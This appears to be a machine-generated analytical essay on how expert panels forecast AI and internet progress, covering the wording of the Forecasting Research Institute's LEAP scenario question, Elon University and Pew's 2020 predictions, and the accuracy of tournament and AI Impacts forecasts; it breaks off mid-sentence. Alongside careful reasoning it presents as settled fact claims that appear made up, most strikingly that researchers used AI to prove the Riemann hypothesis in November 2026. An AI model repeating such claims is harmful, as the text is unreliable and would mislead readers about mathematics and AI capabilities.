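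Some of the written explanations also suggest that panellists gave their own probabilities. One forecaster gave a "roughly ~35% chance of AGI" by the end of 2030, with AGI (artificial general intelligence) meaning AI that could do any remote worker's job at a similar cost. Another wrote that the rapid scenario essentially described AGI, which they expected by 2030. A third, however, considered how people would judge the outcome and expected opinion to stay divided, because AI would excel at some tasks and fail at closely related ones.

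If most panellists gave their own probabilities, the original report was closer to their views than the question's literal wording suggests. But the published explanations are only a selection, so they can't show how many people read the question each way, and an average that mixes shares with probabilities is hard to interpret as either.

### FRI's replies and correction

FRI's Ezra Karger defended asking panellists to predict the panel's answers. He thinks that even if a stubborn panellist might call progress rapid whatever happens, it is useful to learn what that person expects others to say. FRI can also reward accurate predictions of other people's answers. A commenter on titotal's post added that researchers often ask about other people to encourage honest answers on sensitive subjects.

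These are good reasons to ask experts to predict the panel's vote, but that prediction alone can't separate what they think about AI from what they think about the panel. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to misjudge it, gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance of unmistakably rapid progress. titotal therefore suggests also asking for the expert's own probability. FRI could not score that probability objectively, but it could still score the prediction of the vote.

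Karger also argued that the error didn't greatly affect the report's results, because the report had five main findings and several pieces of evidence for each. titotal accepts that the problem doesn't invalidate the rest of the report, but notes that only a handful of its 18 questions were about AI progress in general. FRI's announcement had cited the result twice, and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported the figure as the odds experts gave to rapid progress.

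By early December 2025, FRI had corrected both the report and the announcement. The new wording is that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This corrects the description of the answers, but it can't show what panellists meant by them.

### Later versions of the question

FRI's researchers changed the question for a survey of economists and AI experts that ran from October 2025 to February 2026 (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). They asked respondents for the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of an expert panel at the end of 2030, and reminded them that both the level of AI and the panel's opinion of it were uncertain.

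This question is clearer, but the paper still describes the answers as probabilities that "the world will end up in each of these scenarios". It reports that the average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% probability, although the question was about a panel's verdict. The distinction titotal drew between a verdict and the state of the world applies here too.

The average answers were lower for rapid progress than in 2025:

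| Respondents | Question | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, mid-2025 | Share of votes | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| AI industry and policy experts, 2025–26 | Chance of most votes | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Economists, 2025–26 | Chance of most votes | 39% | 47% | 14% |

The new wording may explain little of the drop, because the respondents were also different. When LEAP gave its experts a shorter version of the new survey in February 2026, the middle half of their answers for rapid progress ranged from 10% to 30%, the same as in 2025. The panellists may have treated the two questions as the same, or the new wording may have lowered their answers while recent progress raised them.

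The new survey also showed respondents the average predictions from the 2025 round, which could have drawn their answers towards those figures. A proper test would have randomly split one panel in half and given each half a different wording at the same time, without showing either half the earlier results.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panellists for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%, and gave a median date of 2050 if the panel did agree. This question has a definite threshold, so panellists don't have to turn their uncertainty into a share of votes. A panel could still declare AGI too early or too late, so the answers aren't quite forecasts of AGI itself.

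The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also uses the scenarios as conditions for other forecasts, which doesn't require panellists to choose between them. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked panellists how likely various harms would be under particular levels of AI progress. Comparing their answers helps show how much of the risk they attribute to rapid progress. Karger and colleagues did the same with economic growth and employment.

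### Nothing below "slow"

Bouchard's main objection would have applied even if the question about votes had been perfectly worded. The slow scenario already describes capable AI, and panellists had no option for a world with less capable AI. Bouchard thinks that scenario is close to AGI and puts the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in 1,000. She would have made the lowest scenario one in which AI stagnated or progressed only modestly.

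People disagreed widely about how demanding the slow scenario was. Murphy said some people thought AI had already reached it in 2025. The original report summarised it as a plateau near current levels, with few improvements. Toby Crisford, a commenter on Bouchard's post, found it "crazy" to say AI had already got there, given what the scenario required in software and customer service. He suggested making the slow option a world with no significant improvement since 2025, and asking separately what people thought AI could already do.

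Murphy replied that "best matching" lets the slow scenario stand for anything slower. He said that covering every possibility would take many more scenarios, and that a longer survey could make answers worse. His team had tried versions with a section on AI's current abilities, but had to weigh their benefits against the extra work for respondents. He thought other LEAP questions, such as the one on AI's impact by 2040, covered the full range better. The lowest level in that question is the impact of a successful product, such as a leading brand of windscreen wiper.

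That is a reasonable defence of the survey as a whole, but panellists' answers to its questions about impact don't show how likely they thought stagnation was. AI could stagnate until 2030 and still have a large impact by 2040, or it could improve quickly but spread slowly.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to FRI, argued that the results were evidence against a strong bias. If panellists had thought the slow scenario was a very high bar, they should have expected most votes to go to it, yet the average prediction was only 28%. Bouchard answered that the wording might have caused the low figure. She added that if most predictions had gone to slow progress, one could equally have argued that panellists had not been misled by the wording. She is right that answers to one version of the question can't show how panellists would have answered another.

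### The "slow" scenario in late 2026

AI has advanced enough since 2025 to compare it with the slow description. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that AI systems already work with high autonomy and surpass experts in certain domains. The comparison looks very different for software and research than for household robots:

| The slow description of 2030 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
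| AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems | Surpassed in mathematics |
| AI can do about half of freelance software jobs that take an expert eight hours | Roughly reached or surpassed |
| AI matches a competent assistant on clear tasks of up to an hour | Reached for many computer tasks, though reliability varies |
| Machines do specific, repetitive tasks in advanced factories | Already common before 2025 |
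| Robots make coffee and load and unload dishwashers in some homes | Depends on how much help and failure a judge allows |

The slow scenario's research item is the clearest case, because it now understates what AI can do in at least one major field. It leaves genuine breakthroughs almost entirely to human-run laboratories, but AI has since solved some famous open problems in mathematics. Other sciences also depend on laboratory work, which takes time and equipment.

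In software, models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person at least a day. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of about three hours with 80% success. The slow scenario involves longer jobs but requires success on only about half of them, so a model could meet it before it could complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The comparison is also inexact because freelance work varies more than a benchmark does.

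Household robots are harder to judge. Bouchard notes that Metaculus forecasters' median date for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032, and that Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, expected a general-purpose humanoid for chores to take about another decade. She sees these dates as evidence that the slow scenario assumes too much progress. But both forecasts are for more capable robots than those in the scenario, which may be slow, work only in some homes and need occasional help.

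FRI's rules add to the difficulty. A robot that needs help with the dishwasher fits the slow description but may not meet the general rule that a capability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional. A panellist would have to decide whether the description or the rule matters more, and then weigh the robot against AI's results in mathematics.

### Why the outcome doesn't settle the argument

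The advances of 2026 make the slow scenario look less ambitious than Bouchard thought, especially in software and research. But they don't show that leaving out a lower option had no effect on the 2025 answers, because that depends on what panellists believed then and how they would have answered if offered one.

Suppose an expert gave progress below the slow scenario a 20% chance in 2025. She also gave slow progress 20%, moderate progress 45% and rapid progress 15%, and she expected the 2030 panel to be unanimous and correct. If she followed the "best match" instruction, she would add the missing 20% to slow progress:

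| Answer | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing 20% added to slow progress | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Missing 20% shared out in proportion | 25% | 56% | 19% |

If the list led her to forget the lower possibility, she might answer as in the second row, much as people spread the probability of a car's unlisted faults across the listed ones. Partition dependence could also pull her answers towards one third each. If the 2030 panel chooses moderate or rapid progress, the distorted answer will probably score better than one that reflected her beliefs, because the wording happened to shift it in the right direction.

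In November 2025, Murphy said that LEAP would test framing and how it collects forecasts, and that FRI would share more about these tests. The later surveys by Karger and colleagues and by LEAP kept the same three descriptions, so they don't test the missing option.

Giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario would directly test whether the three-scenario format affects the forecasts. FRI would need a later date and a new baseline, because AI has already moved well beyond its 2025 level and few experts would now give much weight to the possibility that it will still be near that level in 2030.

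## How the Pew and Elon predictions turned out

FRI has to wait until the end of 2030 to score LEAP's predictions, but the target dates for most of Pew and Elon's older questions have passed. Between 2005 and 2011 they asked their panels 33 questions about life in 2020. In the winter of 2013–14 they asked whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025. Checking the answers takes a lot of judgement because the questions had no resolution rules.

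### Elon's own review

The organisers were the first to check the predictions. Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020) covers nine of the 33 questions under eight subjects, because it combines separate questions on virtual and augmented reality. Six of the nine were agree-or-disagree items and three were scenario pairs.

| Prediction for 2020 | Round | Vote | Reviewers' assessment |
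|---|---|---|---|
| English displaces some languages | 2005–06 | 57% disagreed | Doubters "somewhat accurate, but with large caveats" |
| Virtual reality makes most people more productive and addicts many | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | "Not quite come to fruition" |
| Anyone anywhere can get very cheap mobile service | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | Wide coverage, uneven use and prices |
| The internet makes people significantly more tolerant | 2007–08 | 56% disagreed | No direct verdict, but signs of polarisation |
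| Augmented reality and virtual worlds are popular | 2007–08 | 55% agreed | Not yet |
| Few lines divide work from personal time | 2007–08 | 56% agreed | "Indisputably true" |
| Pair: the internet has, or has not, enhanced intelligence | 2009–10 | 81% to 16% | Evidence on both sides |
| Pair: institutions respond better, or keep their old ways | 2009–10 | 72% to 26% | Mixed |
| Pair: Western technology firms face penalties for helping repressive governments, or profit from it | 2011 | 51% to 34% | Neither came true |

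The review's headline is that "many forecasts were on the mark", and Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) give the same upbeat summary in its PDF edition, *Predicting the Internet*. That summary is generous because only the prediction about work and personal time gets an unqualified pass. The prediction about English gets a qualified pass, three predictions failed, and the verdicts on the other four are mixed or missing.

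The clearest misses are on virtual and augmented reality. According to the 2007–08 scenario, most well-equipped internet users would spend part of their waking hours linked to augmented or alternate worlds, and advanced organisations would need a presence in the "metaverse". By 2020 some people used Snapchat's filters or played Pokémon Go every day, but Vogels and colleagues found that most people did not use augmented reality regularly and even fewer were devoted to virtual reality. Susan Mernit, a former Yahoo executive, had objected at the time that the scenario was "too far out of the mainstream for many Americans". Some people took part in more than one round, so these misses aren't fully independent.

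Other verdicts depend on how strictly one reads the text. In the mobile scenario, service would be available to "anyone anywhere on the globe at an extremely low cost". Elon University reports that about 93% of the world had 3G coverage or better, but only 53.6% of people used the internet in 2019. A gigabyte of mobile data cost $0.88 on average in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and $75.20 in Zimbabwe. The 56% who agreed with the scenario were mostly right on a lenient reading but wrong on a strict one.

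The tolerance scenario was unusual because it included its own measures: less violence, less sectarian strife, and fewer overt acts of bigotry and hate crimes. The reviewers instead cited the number of American hate groups and research on online polarisation. This evidence may well support the doubters, but neither is one of the scenario's measures.

The pair of scenarios about intelligence may have focused on the wrong effect. Nicholas Carr, whose article had inspired the pair, said in 2020 that research had strengthened his case that the internet discourages deep thought. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had argued against Carr, said that he and most of his colleagues had entirely missed the internet's effect on emotion, which neither scenario mentioned.

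The pair about technology firms left out the actual outcome, so everyone who chose a scenario was wrong. In the scenario that 51% chose, a Western telecoms firm that blocked protesters for an authoritarian government would face significant penalties in other markets. In the one that 34% chose, firms would avoid being useful to dissidents and earn significant income by filtering content for such regimes. According to the reviewers, in 2020 some companies helped governments censor critics and others gave critics an outlet. The other 15% of respondents chose neither scenario, compared with the 3% who didn't answer the pair about young people in the same survey.

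### How a bundled scenario became a hit

The successful prediction about work and home life contained several claims, and they did not all come true:

| Claim | Outcome by 2020 |
|---|---|
| Knowledge workers in richer countries mix work and personal time | Largely true, especially after the pandemic began |
| They have "willingly eliminated" the old boundaries | Doubtful, since the pandemic forced many to work at home |
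| The change is a net benefit to people | Not assessed in the review |
| They work wherever they are, including at the gym, the mall or the library | Partly true, though the pandemic closed many such places for months |
| Their company's meeting space may be in virtual reality | Failed, since people met by video call |

Vogels and colleagues acknowledge that the virtual meeting spaces didn't arrive, but count the prediction as true because its overall sentiment held. That is a reasonable way to judge a paragraph of loosely connected claims, but it is unfair to some of the experts who disagreed. The scenario's title ended with "and that's OK", so an expert who expected work to spread into people's evenings and thought this would harm them had good reason to reject the scenario, even though the review counts it as true.

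The pandemic also made the prediction look much more certain than it would have in December 2019. The reviewers' main evidence is that COVID-19 drove many Americans to work entirely from home, which the scenario did not foresee. They also point out that phones and email had blurred the line between work and home well before 2020, so the prediction wasn't pure luck.

### Limits of the review

Rainie and Anderson had run the surveys, so they were partly evaluating their own work. They and Vogels chose which predictions to revisit but gave no rule for choosing. They left out several subjects, including violent opponents of technology, intellectual property, "gamification" and big data. The review omits 24 of the 33 questions, so it can't show how often the panels were right.

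The reviewers also interviewed nine of the original experts and credited several of them with foresight. One was Louis Nauges, a technology strategist who had correctly expected mobile internet to dominate. But in the forecast they quote, he also predicted that most mobile networks would offer at least one gigabit per second, "anywhere, anytime", by 2020. Real networks were far slower. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher, had predicted that by 2020 people would clearly be governing and educating themselves without waiting for institutions. He admitted in his interview that change had been surprisingly slow and would take another ten years.

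Elon University also gives inconsistent dates for some of the questions. It dates the question on English to 2011 in the summary and to 2005–06 in the detailed discussion. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because the discussion counts the question among that round's seven scenarios. The pair on institutions is dated 2005–06 in the summary and 2009–10 further down. These look like slips, but they would mislead anyone comparing the accuracy of nine-year and 15-year forecasts.

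The 81% who thought the internet would enhance intelligence were a share of only the 371 regular participants. Among all 895 respondents, the vote was 76% to 21%.

### Pairs the review left out

The original reports give the wording of many other pairs. The verdicts below on which scenario in each pair was closer to life in 2020 are based on how people used the technology, and another judge might disagree with some of them.

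| Pair (majority's choice first) | Vote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity online is still easy, or sharply curtailed | 55% to 41% | Majority right |
| People work mostly in the cloud and on phones, or with PC software | 71% to 27% | Majority right on balance |
| The open Web dominates, or apps do | 59% to 35% | Minority right on balance |
| Phones nearly replace cash and cards, or cash and cards still dominate | 65% to 33% | Minority right |
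| The internet stays open, or intermediaries control it | 61% to 33% | Both in part |
| Hot gadgets come "out of the blue", or are already evident | 80% to 17% | Undecidable |
| The internet improves reading and writing, or endangers them | 65% to 32% | Undecidable |
| Constant connection helps young people, or harms them | 55% to 42% | Undecidable |

The anonymity pair is the easiest to judge. In the minority's scenario, most online activity would require identification by fingerprint, DNA or retina scan. Fingerprint and face scans did become common, but people mainly used them to unlock phones and approve payments. In most democracies, people could still easily browse or post under a false name. China, where platforms had to collect users' real identities, was closer to the minority's scenario.

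The majority's scenario said only that people could avoid "publicly" disclosing who they were. Larry Masinter, a scientist at Adobe, pointed out in the 2010 report by Anderson and Rainie that users might stay unknown to each other while advertising-funded companies worked hard to identify them. That happened, and the word "publicly" makes it compatible with the majority's scenario.

The cloud pair is harder to judge. Pew Research Center's *The future of cloud computing* (2010) gives two claims for each side, one about how most people would work and one about where developers would innovate. The majority was right about developers, who by 2020 were writing mainly for phones and the internet. Work involved a mixture of installed and cloud software. Someone on a Zoom call in 2020, for example, was often running a program installed on a PC that was useless without Zoom's servers. Most respondents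 had expected this kind of hybrid, and many of them still chose the cloud.

Pew Research Center's *The Future of Apps and Web* describes one future in which most people mostly work, play and communicate on the open Web, with apps as "specialized options", and another in which apps take up most of people's time online. Apps were already beginning to overtake the Web on that measure in June 2011, two months before the survey opened, and by 2020 they accounted for most of the time people spent on smartphones. The Web kept more of its share in office work. Each scenario also included a prediction about how important people would consider the Web, which would take an opinion poll to check.

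Hope may have contributed to that miss, since some who chose the Web said they were voting for the outcome they wanted. The Web led by about 245 votes, so the result would have been a tie if roughly 120 of its 600 supporters, or one in five, had expected apps to win and voted that way.

The majority did worst on payments. Pew Research Center's *The Future of Money in a Mobile Age* reports that 65% expected most people to have "fully adopted" paying by phone, nearly eliminating the need for cash or credit cards. In 2020 cash and cards were still the main ways to pay in most advanced countries. The minority's scenario wrongly predicted that phone payments would not gain much traction, and it offered only one possible explanation, that people would distrust the technology. Two experts' comments were more useful than the vote. Steve Jones, a professor at the University of Illinois-Chicago, expected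 the cost and effort of new equipment to matter more than security. Fred Stutzman of Carnegie Mellon named "legacy infrastructure" as the obstacle and added, "Maybe in 2030."

A judge would also have to decide whether someone who taps a phone that charges her credit card has replaced the card or used it. Christian Huitema, an engineer at Microsoft, had described the electronic wallet as little more than a virtual card, and on that view cards could dominate even if nobody carried one.

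Both sides could claim to have been right about the internet's openness, because the pair of scenarios mixed technical design with control over information. The basic network still carried data between any two computers that used its protocols, as the majority expected. But a few large companies decided what many people saw, and Elon's review reported 213 internet shutdowns by governments in 33 countries in 2019.

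The remaining pairs have no usable test. Clay Shirky, a professor at New York University, called the choice about reading and writing "a distinction without a metric". He expected long fiction to suffer and the display of data to flourish, and there is no agreed way to combine the two into one result. On gadgets, most respondents chose the scenario in which many of the "savviest innovators" would not see them coming. Downes chose it although he thought he could see the breakthrough himself, because he doubted that the people Pew regarded as savvy were looking at it. Both scenarios about young people relied on the doubtful claim that their brains would be "wired" differently.

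Pew and Elon could have clearly resolved the 2009–10 scenario pair about respondents' own relationships by asking the same people the question in 2020.

The majority chose the right scenario in two of the four pairs that had a winner and the wrong one in the other two. Four pairs are too few to show whether the panels had any skill, because coin tosses would get all four right one time in 16. The majorities were also about the same size in both cases, averaging 63% when they were right and 62% when they were wrong.

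### AI, robots and jobs by 2025

The panel split 48% yes to 52% no on the 2014 jobs question. This question should be easier to resolve than a scenario pair because it described one event instead of two stories.

American employers had about 138 million people on their payrolls in early 2014 and about 158 million in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Unemployment was 6.6% in January 2014 and stayed between 4% and 5% throughout 2025. Population growth doesn't explain all of the increase in payrolls, because the share of people aged 25 to 54 who had a job also rose, from about 76% to about 80%.

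These figures are strong evidence against the darkest predictions. Pew Research Center reported that many who answered yes feared "masses of people who are effectively unemployable" and a breakdown of the social order. Stowe Boyd, a technology analyst, thought that self-driving vehicles would immediately put taxi and truck drivers out of work and that teenagers would no longer deliver pizzas. By 2025 driverless taxis were carrying passengers in a few American cities, but people still drove most taxis and trucks.

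But the totals don't answer the question. The change in employment has two parts:

change in jobs = (jobs created by AI and robots − jobs displaced by them) + effect of everything else

The left side is about 20 million. If everything else, from immigration to the recovery after the 2008 financial crisis, would have added 22 million jobs, then AI and robots eliminated a net two million and the correct answer is yes. If everything else would have added 18 million, they created a net two million and the answer is no. Researchers have to estimate the second term because nobody can observe an American economy without AI and robots.

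*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI had fallen relative to that of other workers. The same year, Yale University's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption to the labour market as a whole since the release of ChatGPT. Both findings can be true, because losses in one group can be too small to show up in the total. Neither study counted the jobs that AI had created.

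Counting the jobs that AI created would require defining both "AI" and "created". Vint Cerf of Google expected people to find work making and servicing the new machines, and those jobs are easy to attribute to the machines. John Markoff mentioned search engine optimisation, a job that few people would have predicted 15 years earlier. Whether AI created that job depends on whether Google's ranking software counts as AI and whether software creates the jobs that exist because of it. Marjory Blumenthal, a technology policy analyst, warned that the wider effects "may not be strictly attributable to the uses of automation".

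The question can't be settled as Pew and Elon worded it, partly because it didn't name a country or a starting date. A judge forced to choose for the United States would probably say no, since there is no sign of a large net loss, but couldn't rule out a small one.

Even a clear "no" outcome would not show whose reasoning was right, because people had voted no for different reasons. Cerf argued that technology had historically created more jobs than it destroyed. David Clark of MIT thought machines would not be truly autonomous by 2025. Others expected laws and social resistance to slow employers down. If AI had advanced quickly and created many jobs, Clark would have voted correctly but misjudged the technology.

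Some of the written forecasts are easier to check than the vote. Cerf predicted that people would talk with computers in ordinary language and that Google search would probably become a dialogue. Both had happened by 2025.

News reports made the question even vaguer. IOL's *What about humans in a robot future?* (2014) gave the "good news" that most experts did not expect robots to displace "too many jobs", though it noted that the majority was slim. The 52% had predicted that robots would create at least as many jobs as they displaced, which could still mean displacing a great many. Pew Research Center reported that these experts did expect robots to take over many existing jobs.

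### Who answered

The majority on the jobs question was so small that it could depend on who chose to answer. Pew and Elon invited more than 12,000 people through a list of known experts, several academic and technical mailing lists, and the mailing list of Pew's internet project. Of these, 2,551 answered at least one question, and 1,896, or about 16% of those invited, answered the jobs question.

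About 910 people said yes, but the 655 participants who skipped this question could have changed the result. The yes share among participants would have been 36% if all 655 had said no and 61% if all had said yes. Neither extreme is likely, but yes would have had a majority if 56% of them had chosen it. For the 12,000 people invited, the same calculation gives a range from 8% to 92%.

A small difference in response rates can produce a majority by itself. Suppose experts are evenly divided about a technology. If 20% of the optimists reply to an invitation but only 15% of the pessimists do, optimists will make up 20/35, or 57%, of the panel. Inviting more people would not change that share if the response rates stayed the same.

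Pew and Elon's way of finding experts may have favoured people with strong views. They started with people who had made public predictions about the internet in the early 1990s, then added people with a stake in the technology. They also reached people through Pew's mailing list and, in 2009–10, through Twitter and Facebook. Anderson and Rainie described the respondents to that round as experts and "the highly engaged Internet public", but in their summary of the results they attributed the 76% vote on intelligence to "these experts".

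That round allows a partial test. The report shows the votes of the 371 regular participants beside those of all 895 respondents, and Anderson and Rainie remark that the two columns differ little. But the 371 are in both columns, which hides some of the difference. Subtracting them gives approximate figures for the other 524:

| Majority's choice | 371 regulars | All 895 | Other 524 |
|---|---|---|---|
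| The internet enhances intelligence | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| It improves reading and writing | 69% | 65% | 62% |
| Hot gadgets come "out of the blue" | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| The internet stays open | 63% | 61% | 60% |
| Anonymity online is still easy | 54% | 55% | 56% |

The published figures are rounded, so the last column could be off by about a point. The real gap between the groups is about 1.7 times the gap between the published columns. On intelligence, the real gap is roughly nine points instead of five, with the regulars more optimistic. The same side still wins every vote in both groups.

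That is some reassurance that recruiting newcomers didn't reverse the results. It doesn't show that either group resembled internet experts in general, because people in both groups had chosen to take part. If pessimists were less likely to reply in both groups, the two sets of results would agree but still misrepresent what experts thought.

Hill (2014), in *A critical review of Pew's survey on automation and jobs*, complained that some respondents to the jobs question didn't seem to have any genuine expertise in the subject. The survey asked people for their main area of "Internet interest". About 19% called themselves research scientists and 33% chose "other", but no category identified specialists in employment or robotics, so readers can't compare how labour economists and web developers answered.

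An unrepresentative panel can still forecast well, so opt-in recruitment alone doesn't explain why the prediction about phone payments failed. It may have contributed if people who volunteer for a survey about the internet tend to adopt new technology early and expect others to follow quickly. The sociologist danah boyd made a similar point in the payments survey, predicting that most working-class and lower-middle-class people would be extremely slow to adopt phone payments.

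## How panels that gave probabilities have done on AI

Pew and Elon's votes were hard to grade because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as right. Participants in FRI's 2022 tournament, which produced the 6% and 1% estimates of extinction risk, gave numerical forecasts, and many of the questions had rules for resolving them. The first results show that experts can give scorable probabilities and still be badly wrong about AI.

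### The first 38 questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded the participants, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

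The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later happened. Three are scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

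| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no events, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82 (lower is better). Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25.

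The four results were not independent, because better language models raise scores on all of these tests. Multiplying their probabilities, which gives 1 in 500 for the experts and about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, would therefore be wrong. If the four results always came together or not at all, their joint probability could be as high as the lowest figure in each column, 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. So the table is closer to one big surprise about language models than to four separate ones. FRI also chose these four from a longer list that included other measures of AI progress, so they may show the forecasters at their worst.

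Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters.

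In all these examples, the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, which may partly explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

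However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

FRI explains that the simple rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would have failed completely on the AI tests, where scores rose fast. Its good overall result therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions, and a tournament only about AI might have ranked the rules and the people differently.

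### Experts against skilled forecasters

AI experts predicted AI progress better than forecasters did in FRI's tournament, but not in every comparison. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, asked professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH and MMLU, two of the tests that FRI later used. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they predicted too little progress, and did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023, but were still closer than AI experts.

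A more recent tally matches FRI's ranking. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what AI did over 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow.

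The leaders' good results deserve some caution, because they have commercial reasons to predict fast progress whatever they believe. Those predictions will look perceptive whenever progress is fast. But the leaders also know what their laboratories haven't released yet, which gives them an advantage over an outside panel. We can't tell which explanation is right from eighteen months of unusually fast progress.

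### AI Impacts' milestones after ten years

The longest record of numerical AI forecasts is AI Impacts' list of milestones. In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers about 32 tasks, from folding laundry to winning at poker. Patrick Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked the median forecasts against events up to February 2023. He judged that ten milestones had happened and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21.

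That result is weaker than it sounds. Someone who expected nine of the 32 tasks but had no idea which ones could have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.22. When Levermore randomly swapped the researchers' dates between tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so they did have some idea of which tasks would come first. But they spread their forecasts widely, which worsens the score a lot when the order is partly wrong.

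Levermore's method also put the researchers at a disadvantage by understating some of their probabilities. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted that as 10% in early 2023, although the implied figure must have been higher. AI had achieved six of the 24 tasks he scored at 10%. To test whether the researchers' predictions were generally too early or too late, he multiplied all their waiting times by 1.5 and, separately, divided them by 1.5. Both changes made the score worse.

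By 2026, ten years on, 28 of the 32 tasks had reached the date by which the median researcher gave them at least an even chance of being feasible, and nine of those had reached the 90% date. This implies that researchers expected at least 18 to be feasible by now. Levermore's ten are still feasible, and five more have joined them, which makes 15. The new ones are translating like a fluent amateur, writing good school essays, reading aloud like a voice actor, proving publishable theorems and matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition. Several others, such as phone banking, are arguable, so the total is again not far from what the researchers expected.

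For individual tasks, the table compares the dates by which researchers expected an even chance that AI could do each one with how things stand in late 2026. The 2016 dates come from Levermore and the 2023 dates from Grace and colleagues. The verdicts use the survey's test of whether a leading laboratory could do the task within a year if it tried.

| Task | Even chance, 2016 survey | Even chance, 2023 survey | Late 2026 |
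|---|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2045 | Reached |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | By 2033 | Reached |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | Not asked | 2050 | Reached |
| Build a payment website from scratch | Not asked | By 2028 | Reached |
| Study a question in machine learning and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | Not asked | 2042 | Probably reached |
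| Replicate a machine-learning paper | Not asked | 2035 | Probably reached |
| Wire a new home | Not asked | 2040 | Not reached |

About half of all events should come before their 50% dates, so an early arrival isn't a mistake in itself. But the forecasts for publishable theorems and long-standing problems were large misses, because both came about two decades early or more, even measured against the 2023 dates. The 2016 forecasts also erred in the other direction. The median researcher gave robots an even chance of folding laundry as well as people by early 2022, and AI an even chance of beating the best players of the video game StarCraft by 2021. Levermore judged that neither had happened by February 2023, and noted then that AI had advanced faster than expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics.

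A correct total can therefore hide big errors that cancel out. It would have done little to help a laundry company or a mathematics department planning its next decade of hiring.

The 2022 survey did no better on theorems. Grace and colleagues compared the answers of researchers who named years in 2022 and 2023. The typical predicted wait for publishable theorems had changed by less than a tenth of a year, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out between the surveys. Both surveys also repeated every task from 2016, whether or not AI could already do it, so by October 2023 researchers were giving dates for some tasks that Levermore considered done.

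### One Millennium Prize Problem

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, and people had solved only one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts. Murphy and colleagues report that the median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said less than 30% and another quarter said more than 81%. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems.

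The 60% forecast was on the correct side of 50%, and its Brier penalty is 0.16. But one event can't show whether 60% was the right probability. Even 20 independent 60% forecasts from one expert would give only a rough answer. If the expert is perfectly calibrated, about 12 of the 20 events should happen, but 10 or 14 would be unremarkable.

The event does provide some evidence about which of two disagreeing experts is the better forecaster. If one gave it a probability of 81% and the other 30%, its occurrence favors the first by a ratio of 2.7 to 1. That is far from enough to justify ignoring the second.

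How early the proof came is more surprising than the fact that it came. The median forecast for 2040 doesn't show how the experts spread that chance over the years, but suppose each expected the same chance every year:

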